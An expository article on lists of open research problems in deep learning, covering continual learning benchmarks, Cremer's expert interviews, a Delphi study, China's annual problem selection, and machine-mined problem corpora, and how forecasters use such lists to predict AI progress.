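# Lists of open research problems in deep learning and their use in forecasting AI progress

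## What a list of open problems in deep learning contains

Lists of open problems in deep learning describe what the field cannot yet do or does not yet understand. Researchers write them to direct their own work and to attract newcomers, funders write them to decide what to pay for, and forecasters use them to help predict progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The items range from mathematical questions that fit into one sentence to topics as broad as the future of work.

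Deep learning is the end-to-end training of many-layered neural networks by differentiable computation. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers that each feed the next. "Differentiable" means calculus can be used to find how a small change in any weight would affect the error in the output. "End-to-end" means training adjusts all the layers together, from raw input to finished answer, with no hand-built stages in between. The large language models behind today's chatbots are deep learning systems.

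Many of the lists compare deep learning with a distant goal, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is AI that matches people at economically relevant work. Studies define HLMI differently. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), a paper on early warning signs of AI progress, defines it as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive measures that such work requires. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues defines it as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the first definition and still do worse work than a specialist and cost more, so a problem that blocks one kind of HLMI need not block the other.

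### One problem in four forms

A list can present the same gap in knowledge as an open problem, a limitation, a milestone or a benchmark, and the form affects what people can predict about it. Continual learning, the effort to make systems that keep learning without losing what they already know, has appeared in all four forms.

An open problem is a question or task that the field regards as unsolved at a stated date. One example is continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical statement of the problem. Training data arrive as a sequence of tasks, each with its own distribution of examples and its own measure of error. When the model reaches task *k*, it has to fit that task while keeping the sum of its expected errors on tasks 1 to *k* low, although the data from the earlier tasks are now wholly or partly unavailable. Because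 the same weights serve all the tasks, adjusting them for the new task can ruin the model's performance on the old ones, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A limitation is something that an expert or a paper says current methods do badly or not at all. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, writes that neural networks "tend to forget old knowledge, when learning new knowledge". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant whose training ended in January. It does not know the software libraries of March, and it repeats a mistake even after a hundred corrections. A limitation can shrink as methods change while the problem stays open. Chan considers forgetting less of an issue than it was, because large models have more capacity and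 developers can mix old data into new training. But most current fixes work for a single step and do not accumulate.

This complaint can be reworded as a milestone, an ability to be reached. Cremer and Whittlestone word it as "the ability to learn continuously as new data is acquired". In the 2024 reprint of their paper, they explain that they start from limitations because machine learning researchers know the faults of the methods they use every day, whereas asking them for the milestones on the way to HLMI takes them outside their expertise. The forecaster then rewords the faults that the researchers name. The rewording doesn't establish when the milestone has been reached, because it leaves open how much new data the system must learn from, over how long, and with how much forgetting.

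Benchmarks do supply one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, put AI systems through sequences of related tasks in six domains. In one of these, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it earns more the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the tables change their names, so that some of what the system has learned is now wrong. To separate learning from plain ability, the researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on every question, and compute

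gain = (reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without).

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history of the run in its input, reached 25.4%. Systems with purpose-built memories generally did worse, and Asawa and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that reliable learning of this kind "remains an open problem".

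A different benchmark can put the line somewhere else. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from examples. Each of 25 rules comes back eight times with new grids, often after a long gap. Wrong answers and requests for examples both add penalty points. The researchers then freeze the system, test it on new puzzles under the familiar rules and on 100 puzzles under unfamiliar rules, and calculate how much lower its penalty is than that of the same system after a memory wipe. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, a method that stores a checked program for every rule reduced the penalty by 65% on the familiar rules and by 3% on the unfamiliar ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training the model's weights to imitate a teacher model reduced it by 57% and 29%, respectively.

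The continual learning item may cover several problems. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods and finds that none handles every kind of change. Some learn new material quickly but overwrite the old, while others keep the old but have trouble learning the new. The paper concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". A forecast that continual learning will be "solved" by some year therefore needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for what counts as solved. A score on a named benchmark can serve as the criterion, but the forecast then covers only the score, not whether models have the underlying ability.

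### Four kinds of list

The most exact lists come from mathematics. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), an annual meeting on the mathematics of machine learning, holds a session for open problems and prints the selected ones in its proceedings. COLT's *Call for Open Problems* (2026) allows both invited and open submissions. Authors have four pages, excluding references, to state the problem, explain why it matters and report partial results or known barriers. Submissions must be signed and have a title beginning with "Open Problem:". The organisers advise authors to reconsider submitting if they are unsure that a paper solving the problem would clearly deserve a place at the conference. An older notice in Communications of the ACM, for a session that COLT shared with the machine learning conference ICML, mentions some benefits to the author: writing a question down precisely often clarifies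 it, the problem becomes a citable publication, and "some very intelligent bored people" might solve it.

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed an invited problem titled *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* A linear model predicts by adding up fixed features of its input, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a well-behaved neural network can learn a family of rules by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of reducing error, whatever the mix of inputs. The problem is whether a linear model can always learn that family too. If it can, the advantage of networks depends on the mix of inputs. A proof or a single counterexample would settle the question.

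Forecasters can date progress on questions this precise. At COLT in 2019, Tom Viering, Alexander Mey and Marco Loog asked whether more data reliably improves results. Later work showed that it does not always do so, and OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 Pro helped resolve a further question in this line of research, about maximum likelihood estimators, a standard tool for fitting statistical models.

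Project suggestions are looser. OpenAI published *Requests for Research* in June 2016 as a collection of problems for people entering the field and for practitioners who wanted to exercise their skills. The archived version holds 14 requests, rated from one to three for difficulty. One with the top rating reads: "Given some brief text describing a short program, generate the program's source code." A note adds that this goal was beyond the algorithms of the time. Some requests include a criterion for success. One is for a network that writes jokes, which "should be actually funny". Another is for a version of a particular learning algorithm that needs a third of the experience on a named set of simulated tasks, with no loss in final reward.

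The difficulty ratings are rough forecasts. OpenAI gave its lowest rating to a program that turns pictures of formulas into typesetting code. This was a substantial project, but it was rated easiest because OpenAI knew that existing methods could do it. The sequel, OpenAI's *Requests for Research 2.0*, extended the scale to five stars and gave the fifth only to solving olympiad inequality problems automatically. It also reported that the original list had led to several papers. Both lists favour projects that one person could start on, so they poorly represent what the field lacked.

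Lists of missing abilities are meant to be fairly comprehensive. Carla Zoe Cremer's interview study yielded 40 limitations of deep learning, and Cremer and Whittlestone restate such limitations as abilities. Object permanence, for instance, is "the ability to represent objects as consistently existing even when out of sight". Such abilities are easy to understand, but it can be hard to show that a machine has them. Psychologists can test infants for object permanence, but the same table includes conscious perception, the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective, for which there is no agreed test in a machine.

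The broadest items are scientific and social challenges. Schmidt Sciences' *About the Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (2023) sets out ten for the AI2050 research programme. The fifth reads: "Solved the economic challenges and opportunities resulting from AI and its related technologies." The programme defines "solve" to include dramatic advances, or enough progress to stay well ahead of the difficulties as they change, so nobody could name the day on which this problem is solved. Items also differ in scope from list to list. Causal reasoning is a separate entry among Cremer's limitations but only one of several examples within Schmidt Sciences' first problem, so comparing the number of problems on two lists, or the share of them solved, means very little.

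### Why forecasters want such lists

Before they turned to lists, forecasters mostly asked experts when advanced AI would arrive. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, with 352 respondents, some were confident of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within a decade, while others gave it a 10% chance by the end of the century. Averaging the answers hides this disagreement and does not resolve it. Cremer and Whittlestone object that such surveys cannot show which respondents forecast better, why they disagree, or what would change their minds.

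A list of open problems at least makes disagreements about AI timelines more specific. If an expert predicts only that advanced AI will arrive in 2060, nobody can check the prediction for decades. An expert who also says that it will take that long because current systems cannot keep learning after training gives colleagues a claim they can dispute now, and progress on continual learning should change the predicted date. Lists also help projects that track AI progress through benchmark scores and similar indicators. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that such projects don't systematically try to work out which indicators matter most for later progress.

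Lists may support two kinds of forecast. One is about when a given problem will be solved, expressed as the probability of a solution by a given date. The other is about where progress will come, meaning which of the listed problems will be solved first or which line of research will produce the solution. A forecaster can be right about either and wrong about the other. Suppose problems A and B have constant, independent hazard rates (the chance per unit of time that a problem still open is solved) of 0.2 a year for A and 0.1 a year for B. The average wait is then 5 years for A and 10 for B, and the chance that A is solved first is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or two in three. If better tools double both rates, the average waits drop to 2.5 and 5 years, but the chance that A is solved first is still two in three. A forecaster who missed the speed-up would expect both solutions too late but still give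 the right odds on which comes first.

The other sense of *where* also applies to continual learning. Hou and colleagues describe how research has spread from changing a model's weights to building up memories, skill libraries and rules of interaction outside the model. Lenton and colleagues' puzzle results favour changing the weights when the aim is to handle unfamiliar tasks. These results are some evidence about which approach is more promising, but they come from small models on one type of puzzle and don't indicate when continual learning will be solved.

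To get from a list to either forecast, the forecaster first collects problems by questioning researchers or searching their publications, then merges duplicates and rewrites the limitations as milestones. Next, the forecaster compares the reasons behind the experts' disagreements to find the questions that divide them. A dependency map, a diagram with arrows from each milestone to others that it makes more likely, shows which advances would make many more likely. Once each problem has a resolution criterion, the forecaster can estimate dates from past rates of success and expert judgement, and rank the problems by which is likely to be solved first. The forecaster can check this method by comparing old lists with what happened.

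## Collecting problems by asking researchers

The most direct way to collect open problems is to ask the people who work on them. Forecasters use the term elicitation for collecting experts' judgements under a fixed procedure, by interview, questionnaire or workshop. The procedure affects who gets asked and who decides which answers go on the list. Carla Zoe Cremer's *Deep limitations?* (2021) documents both for 25 interviews from 2019 and early 2020.

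### How Cremer chose the experts

Cremer wanted to hear as many different arguments as possible, not to measure how many experts held each view, so the study combined stratified and purposive sampling. Stratified sampling means dividing a population into groups and drawing people from each. Cremer's groups were disciplines, academic ranks and sectors (universities and industry). Purposive sampling means choosing people for what they are likely to contribute, not at random. Within each group, Cremer looked for researchers who had given a relevant talk, written a relevant article or worked for an organisation that tries to study or build HLMI.

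Cremer included a mix of disciplines in response to earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues had contacted only authors from two machine learning conferences. Cremer argued that experts on intelligence are much harder to identify than experts on machine learning, and that people who study minds and brains should also be consulted. Cremer also doubted that experts without forecasting training could give reliable dates, and so did not ask for any.

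The 25 interviewees were eight machine learning researchers, seven computer scientists specialising in AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and one engineer. Seven were professors, nine were postdoctoral or senior researchers at universities, six were researchers in companies or institutes, and three were doctoral students. Cremer and Whittlestone's 2020 workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, uses the same interviews but classifies the interviewees differently, with nine in machine learning, five in computer science and a separate category for animal cognition. Some interviewees had worked in several fields, so the labels are partly a matter of judgement.

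Cremer also selected experts partly for convenience, preferring those who lived nearby or already knew the concept of HLMI. Cremer identified the latter through their public statements about advanced AI or recommendations from other interviewees. Most worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. Researchers who consider HLMI too vague to discuss are less likely to have spoken about it or to be recommended, so the sample probably has too few of them. The bias Cremer reports is towards white men, who made up 23 of the 25 interviewees. Several women but no men declined an interview. One interviewee knew Cremer personally.

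### The interviews

Cremer met each expert individually, once, for 30 to 60 minutes. All of them received the same definition of HLMI, which required algorithms to match average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer acknowledges that no such tests exist for algorithms, but regards this as an advantage because it left the experts free to decide which abilities to discuss. It also led them to name very different kinds of limitation. Some named adversarial attacks, a well-defined technical fault in which a small deliberate change to an input makes a network misread it. Conscious perception, for which there is no agreed test, also came up.

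The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a guide with core questions but the experts could answer at length and in their own way. One question was "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" Cremer also asked whether success at image recognition shows that neural networks understand concepts, why nobody could yet automate the writing of a scientific paper's discussion section, and whether the expert saw limitations that others seemed to miss.

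Cremer adapted the questions to each interviewee's expertise, so philosophers did not have to answer questions about adversarial attacks, or machine learning researchers questions about child development. This makes it hard to tell why an interviewee did not mention a problem. If only one interviewee had raised adversarial attacks, the others might have thought them unimportant, or the subject might never have come up in their interviews.

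The questions also encouraged criticism, because even an expert who thought deep learning had hardly any serious limits would have had to say what it could never do. All 25 experts named limitations, and all considered deep learning useful. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how far deep learning was from HLMI.

### From recordings to a list

Cremer collected every limitation that an interviewee explicitly named into a list of 40 entries, each with a short paraphrased explanation. The list keeps the experts' own terms, even where two terms might refer to the same problem, and does not name the experts. Cremer deliberately left the entries unsorted and added no references to the research literature, because an argument with many references might look stronger than one with few.

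In a separate analysis of the interviews, Cremer looked for the reasons behind the disagreements. Cremer used inductive content analysis, in which the researcher sorts passages by themes drawn from the text rather than from an existing theory. If an optimist and a pessimist about deep learning relied on the same theme to reach opposite conclusions, Cremer recorded the theme as an origin of disagreement, and found five in total.

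Cremer conducted all the interviews, took all the notes and did all the coding, as researchers call this sorting. A common safeguard is to have two people code the same passages separately and then calculate how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. One measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two coders who agree on 80% of passages, when chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa can't be calculated with a single coder. The lack of a second coder matters more for the five disputes than for the 40 limitations. An expert who says that networks cannot reason about causes has named a limitation, but deciding whether a remark about image recognition is an argument about abstraction takes interpretation. A different researcher might still have split or paraphrased the answers differently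 when listing the limitations.

### The same interviews as 34 milestones

In the 2020 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone reworded the limitations as milestones and linked these in a dependency map. Their list has 34 entries, ten of which are paraphrased here.

| Milestone | The ability that experts found lacking |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Detecting causal relations in data and generalising from them |
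| Common sense | Having background beliefs that help with many kinds of task |
| Variable binding | Attaching symbols to what the system has learned, so that it can reuse it in new cases |
| Analogical reasoning | Noticing abstract similarities between different domains |
| Grammar | Building correct sentences and breaking them down into their parts |
| Positing unobservables | Allowing for things that nobody can observe directly, for instance when moving through an environment |
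| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge and retrieving it in a form that suits new tasks |
| Efficient learning | Learning from small amounts of data |
| Metric identification | Finding a measure of success for a complex task such that a system that maximises it does what people intended |
| Interpretability | People's ability to understand what happens inside a network well enough to change it |

The list mixes different kinds of entries. Interpretability would be achieved by people, and a system could conceivably reach HLMI without anyone understanding how it worked. Metric identification could also be a job for the developers, who choose what a system should maximise. Efficient learning and continual learning come in degrees. Other milestones, such as visual question answering (answering open-ended questions about an image), are already close to being tasks with a score.

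Some of the 34 milestones overlap. For example, continual learning and the ability to learn from a stream of changing data are listed separately, but it is hard to imagine a system that fully achieves one and fails at the other. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that analogical reasoning is close to cross-domain generalisation, the ability to apply what a system has learned in one domain to another. They also consider variable binding close to representation, the ability to learn abstract descriptions of the environment. In the list they define variable binding as attaching symbols to learned representations, but when discussing the overlap they describe it as forming placeholder concepts. They leave it to later research to decide which milestones are separate.

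Duplicate entries affect forecasts that measure progress by counting solved problems. If three entries describe the same problem under different names, one advance would remove all three from the list, and progress would seem three times as fast as it was. If the forecaster merges entries too readily, progress can seem slower than it was, because solving one part of a merged entry doesn't change the count.

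The same 25 interviews produced both the list of 40 and the list of 34, which illustrates how much the total depends on such decisions. The list of 34 was published first, while Cremer's paper was still in preparation. Adversarial attacks, which interviewees named as a limitation, are not among the 34 milestones. Some other differences may come from splitting or merging answers. Cremer calls the list of 40 a temporary best estimate and thinks the true number could be larger, because some limitations are still unknown, or much smaller, because some of those listed overlap.

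### What 25 interviews can establish

Interviews on this scale are a good way to find arguments. If a tenth of all experts would raise an argument when asked, the chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen experts raises it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. For an argument that only one expert in 50 would raise, the chance falls to about 40%. Cremer's sample was not random, so these figures are probably too low for arguments that are common in philosophy or neuroscience but rare in machine learning, and too high for arguments common among people the sample tended to leave out.

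Measuring how common a view is takes far more people than collecting problems does. If five out of 25 randomly chosen experts named the same limitation, the share in the whole field could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41% (the 95% confidence interval). This range would not apply to Cremer's interviews, because the sample was deliberately unrepresentative and the questions varied. Cremer does not report how many people named each limitation, and warns against using the sample to estimate how common a view is among experts.

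Interviews cannot establish that a limitation is real. Cremer reports what experts believed without judging whether they were right. Cremer and Whittlestone warn that machine learning researchers may overrate the importance of the areas they work on, while experts from other fields often don't fully understand what current systems can do. Including psychologists and philosophers therefore makes the list more varied, but it may also add entries that a machine learning specialist would have removed, and only experiments can settle whether those limitations are real.

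Even careful experiments might not settle some entries on the list, because the experts did not agree on what deep learning is. If a neural network overcomes a limitation only with the help of a conventional search program, experts could disagree about whether deep learning had overcome it. Cremer also suspected that interviewees meant different things by words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation". Cremer advises caution in using the list for estimates more than a few years ahead, because the methods that people call deep learning will change.

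### A Delphi study of forecasting questions

The Delphi method can produce a ranking, which Cremer's interviews did not. Panel members answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the method to write a research agenda. The agenda covers open problems in forecasting AI rather than limitations of deep learning. But the procedure would work equally well for those limitations, and they suggest using it to find near-term developments in AI that forecasters could try to predict.

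Fifteen of the 32 people invited to the panel took part: five from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. Those invited had experience in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting or related planning techniques. In the first round, panel members answered four open questions: whether forecasting AI progress was, or could be, a well-defined research topic, which questions researchers should prioritise, which methods they should use, and what they were neglecting.

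Four facilitators then removed duplicates, grouped similar answers and paraphrased most of them. They put the result in a shared document where the panel could comment anonymously. Members could have debated one another at this stage, but commenting was optional and produced only two minor comments. In the second round, 12 of the 15 members scored 38 questions and 29 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. They could skip items, and most questions received eight or nine scores for importance.

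The table gives the three questions with the highest average importance, followed by the most feasible and the least feasible question.

| Question, in paraphrase | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can forecasters best validate forecasts of AI progress, with historical data or near-term progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How can forecasts inform decision makers and lead to suitable measures? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
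| Which questions or targets matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| How should forecasters combine and report metrics? | 4.09 | 4.31 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting of AI progress be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |

The panel considered the effectiveness of long-term forecasts important but gave the question the lowest feasibility score of all, presumably because such forecasts take so long to check. A ranking by importance alone would not have shown this. A survey on the limitations of deep learning could use the same two scales to separate the problems that experts think matter most from those they think researchers can solve soon.

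The order of the top-ranked questions is uncertain. The question in first place has eight scores with a standard deviation of 0.74, which gives a standard error of 0.74 ÷ √8, or about 0.26. The gap between first and third place is only 0.14, so replacing a few panel members could easily have reversed their order. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider the skipped questions a serious problem because nobody knows whether members left them blank for lack of expertise, time or interest.

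Gruetzemacher and colleagues think imprecise wording may also have lowered one question's score. The question of how to develop a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, comparable to psychometrics in humans, averaged 3.00 for importance, tying for last place. But among the methods, combining measurements into metrics for comparison with humans averaged 4.20 and came third, and they consider the two much the same idea. The facilitators also accidentally left the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" out of the scoring. It headed the first group on their list, which they had ordered mainly by how many answers each group had attracted.

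The panel was also not representative of everyone invited. All 17 invitees who did not take part had published on AI forecasting, but five of the 15 participants, all developers of forecasting platforms, had not. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as some evidence of self-selection, though they believe a different panel would have had similar main priorities.

### China's annual selection by committee

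The China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body of the country's scientific societies, has published a selection of major problems every year since 2018. Its 2026 list covers all of science and technology, including AI. *中国科协发布2026前沿科学问题* (Liu, 2026), a Xinhua news report, describes how the association chose the problems. Ten national societies and seven consortia of societies organised the nominations, and 70 scientists proposed 84 problems. A group of 23 academicians and other experts reviewed them in two rounds. The 30 selected problems, 36% of those nominated, brought the total since 2018 to 279.

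The winners fall into three equal groups: frontier scientific questions, engineering challenges and industrial technology problems. The association looked for problems that were innovative, strategically important and at the frontier, and that would lead their field, according to *2026重大科学问题、工程技术难题和产业技术问题发布* (Dai, 2026), a report in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The reviewers read and discussed the nominations, then voted.

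Six of the 30 titles Dai lists are chiefly about AI or its uses. Two are scientific questions: how to measure embodied autonomous intelligence (in systems with a physical body, such as robots) and how it evolves, and how AI could help build networks of communicating agents for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Three are engineering challenges: developing robots, driven by large models, that explore and work in space on their own; using AI to design nutritional ingredients and manufacture functional foods; and creating a highly realistic simulation of intelligence from the fine structure of the whole brain. The sixth is an industrial problem, redesigning digital systems to withstand cyber threats in the age of AI. A seventh title, on the principles of computing that resembles biology, is a borderline case.

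Hardly any of these resemble Cremer's limitations. The interviewees named things that neural networks do badly, whereas most of the Chinese titles describe something to build or a sector to improve. The item on measuring embodied intelligence comes closest to describing a gap in understanding, but its title doesn't indicate what would count as an answer. The same list of scientific questions also includes the Hodge conjecture, a geometry problem stated as precisely as COLT's open problems. A forecaster could give odds on the conjecture as written, but would have to rewrite the AI items first.

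### What each procedure tends to miss

Cremer's list is unranked, so a forecaster cannot tell from it which limitations experts considered the most serious. An interviewer could address this by asking every expert to rank the same items. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone recommend following the interviews with a survey of a much larger group to find out which milestones are widely accepted as important, though their own trial of the method relied on the original interviews. A single round of interviews also cannot show how views change over time. The interview series that Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues began with *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) is meant to track such changes, with new interviewees in each edition.

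A Delphi process can push outliers towards the group. A panel member who gives a problem a 2 and then learns that the average is 4.5 may raise the score because the others have good reasons, or just to avoid standing out, and the final figures look the same either way. This is an inference from how the method works. The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues can't confirm it, because the panel scored the items only once, without seeing the group's scores first. The study does show that minority views can get lost in other ways. The facilitators acknowledge that their paraphrases left out nuances, and averages can hide a split. The question of whether to measure AI progress by tasks or by abilities had a middling average importance of 3.22, but the standard deviation was 1.48, about twice that of the top-ranked question, so some members evidently considered it important and others did not.

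Committees probably favour problems that someone would pay to have solved, though the evidence is indirect. The Chinese association asks for strategic importance and reserves a third of the places for industrial problems, and most of the AI problems it chose in 2026 are applications. A complaint about how networks represent abstract concepts would be harder to justify by those criteria. But the nominators may have proposed few problems of that kind. Neither Liu nor Dai lists the 54 unsuccessful nominations, which would show whether the committee rejected any.

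## Collecting problems from published work

People who compile lists of open problems can also take them from what researchers have published. A published problem has a date and a wording that anyone can check, and nobody has to agree to an interview. But the compilers can't ask what the author meant, and they miss the views of people who don't write about the difficulties of their field. These lists range from 11 arguments that two people picked by hand to machine-made collections with more than 10,000 entries.

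### Lists compiled by hand

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) lists published arguments that the techniques of the time would not be enough for human-level AI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, took its definition of human-level AI from the survey by Grace and colleagues. It defined "current methods" only loosely, as methods that involve no qualitatively new ideas.

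Robert Long and Asya Bergal read the prominent criticisms they already knew of, searched for further sources from there, and asked colleagues familiar with AI for recommendations. They included arguments that they found plausible or believed other researchers took seriously, and did not rate their strength. A work could appear on the list if it gave grounds for pessimism, even if its author had never claimed that current methods would fail.

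They left out arguments that machines might perform as well as people but lack inner features such as consciousness, because such machines would transform the world with or without those features. They would probably have excluded conscious perception, which came up in Cremer's interviews. They also left out arguments that only weaken the case for optimism, such as the claim that people had overstated recent progress.

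Eight of the 11 arguments take what AI Impacts calls the inside view, meaning that they concern the specifics of current methods. One is that intelligence relies on prior knowledge that nobody can yet build into a machine, and another is that training a system to human level would take more data than anyone could gather. The other six each name a capacity that current methods supposedly cannot produce:

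- building rich causal models of the world
- compositionality, or working out the meaning of new combinations from familiar parts
- learning abstract rules instead of statistical patterns
- dealing with hierarchical structure, such as that of language
- transferring lessons from one task to another
- using common sense to understand language and new situations

AI Impacts notes that a critic can reject any of these by denying either that human-level intelligence requires the capacity or that current methods can't produce it.

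The three outside-view arguments are based on comparisons with similar cases rather than on how the methods work. Some tasks set decades earlier were still unsolved, past researchers had wrongly expected human-level AI from the methods of their day, and breakthroughs in some other fields had taken centuries. A forecaster can reword the six capacities as milestones, but the outside-view arguments are about how long progress takes, so they are more useful for choosing a base rate (how often people solved similar problems in a given period).

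All eight inside-view arguments on the list cite work that the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote or co-wrote, and four cite only his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as eight independent opinions. A search that starts from famous critiques probably tends to produce this kind of overlap.

The AI2050 list is based on the question of which problems people would have solved if, in 2050, AI had turned out to be hugely beneficial. According to Schmidt Sciences, it draws on earlier work by the programme's co-chairs, Eric Schmidt and James Manyika, and on numerous conversations with people who develop AI or study its effects. The categories are meant to be fairly distinct, and the list is not presented as complete. Its items have no references and the people consulted are not named, so a reader can't tell who considered causal reasoning a hard problem,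 or why.

In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) took a list of ten problems as given, looked for significant work on each from 2017 to 2022, and described the research needed in the coming decades. Because they started with a fixed list, their search was unlikely to identify an eleventh problem. They covered publications up to January 2023 and warned of "a good chance" that many of their claims about AI's limitations would be invalid within one or two years. They also concluded that researchers could hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions" of the problems, but left others to define those versions.

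### Compiling a corpus by machine

Language models can now read far more documents than a pair of researchers can. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) used them to collect research-level mathematics problems as training material for other AI models. A forecaster compiling a list of open problems would need to take much the same steps.

They first found 1,233 documents: 524 papers whose titles or abstracts mention open or unsolved problems, 161 web pages, and 548 edited lists or sheets from workshop sessions where mathematicians pose questions. The search for papers would have missed those that raise a question only in their closing paragraphs.

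An AI agent, the Extractor, then handled one document at a time. It located the full text and discarded any document behind a paywall or under a restrictive licence. It also skipped false hits, such as papers that used the phrase "open problem" without posing one. In the remaining documents, it mapped the sections, copied each open question word for word, and drafted a self-contained version of it, searching the text for definitions. The median document yielded 10 questions, but one yielded 358.

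Many of these versions still relied on notation or assumptions from the original paper. Another agent, the Refiner, reread the source, added the missing context, and searched up to ten later papers for background and for signs that someone had solved the problem. The average statement grew from 290 to 1,192 characters. Another language model judged 500 random records and considered 94.2% of the refined statements self-contained, compared with 67.2% of the Extractor's versions.

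Rewriting could also change the problem. Four doctoral students in mathematics reviewed the refined statements, and in only five of their 138 reviews did they report a specific defect that could mislead or block a specialist. But the students chose problems they felt familiar with, and they rated whether each statement was clear and complete, not whether the problem was still open.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) mostly gathers existing lists of problems. Its register has 71 sources, including problem lists, workshop reports, prize pages and blogs, and 62 had contributed 12,151 records by October 10, 2026. Seven collections supplied 95% of the records. For other sources, including a well-known notebook of problems in group theory, it stores references but not the problem statements.

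Each record shows where the problem came from. The record for a number theory question by Paul Erdős and John Selfridge, for example, includes the statement, the source, the source's terms of reuse, the import date, and the date to which the status applies. Only 28% of the records in the corpus include the year in which somebody first posed the problem. Forecasters need that year to work out how long such problems usually stay open.

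Other tools look for telltale wording. SciLag's *What is Problem Mining?* describes a tool that periodically scans the full texts of new papers for discussions of open problems or conjectures and displays short snippets. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) covers natural language processing. Its extraction program searches conclusions, final paragraphs, and sections with headings such as "Limitations" or "Future Work", and flags sentences with words such as "could" or phrases such as "we plan to". The researchers also trained a classifier to separate future-work sentences from others, and used a language model to label the items for the final dataset of 72,070 items from 23,113 papers.

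That is about three items per paper, and many may be of little use to a forecaster. A plan to test a method in two more languages fits the pattern as well as a fundamental question about how networks represent meaning. But the dataset has separate categories for extensions of existing work and for new directions, so a forecaster could start with the new directions.

### Mining papers for limitations of language models

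Papers that describe the limitations of language models seldom present them as open problems, so anyone compiling a list has to search for descriptions of limitations instead. For *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Most were preprints (papers posted online before formal publication), and the rest came from major conferences and one journal.

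Kostikova and colleagues first kept the 64,110 papers with at least one of 90 keywords in the title or abstract. The language model Llama-3.1-70b then rated each abstract from 0 (no mention of language models) to 5 (an exclusive focus on their limitations) and copied out the relevant passages. The researchers kept the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher. This excluded 24,721 papers rated 2, which mention a limitation only briefly, often to justify a new method.

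To test the ratings, they had people label 445 abstracts. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.75 among the human labellers and 0.74 between the model and the human labels. The human labels were an imperfect standard because one master's student labelled 195 of the abstracts alone. When the model erred, it tended to overrate how much a paper discussed limitations, so the total of 14,648 may be somewhat too high.

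The researchers sorted the passages into topics by two methods. The single-topic method groups passages with similar content and assigns each paper to at most one topic. The multi-topic method uses a language model to name the topics and assign each paper all that apply. In the conference set, reasoning was the largest topic under both methods, with 36.4% of limitation papers under the single-topic method and 26.3% under the multi-topic method. Among preprints, the largest topic under the single-topic method was social bias (16.8%), just ahead of security risks (15.9%), with reasoning at 10.9%. The largest under the multi-topic method was trustworthiness, which the single-topic method did not produce as a topic.

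Work on limitations grew even faster than work on language models in general, and by early 2025 it made up more than 30% of papers on language models. Under the multi-topic method, the share of limitation preprints on generalisation fell from around 35% in the second quarter of 2022 to 20%, and the share on bias and fairness fell from nearly 25% to about 13%. The share on multimodality, the handling of images and other inputs besides text, rose from about 2% to nearly 10%. In the conference set, the only statistically significant trend was a rise in work on long inputs, from around 2% to a peak of 10%.

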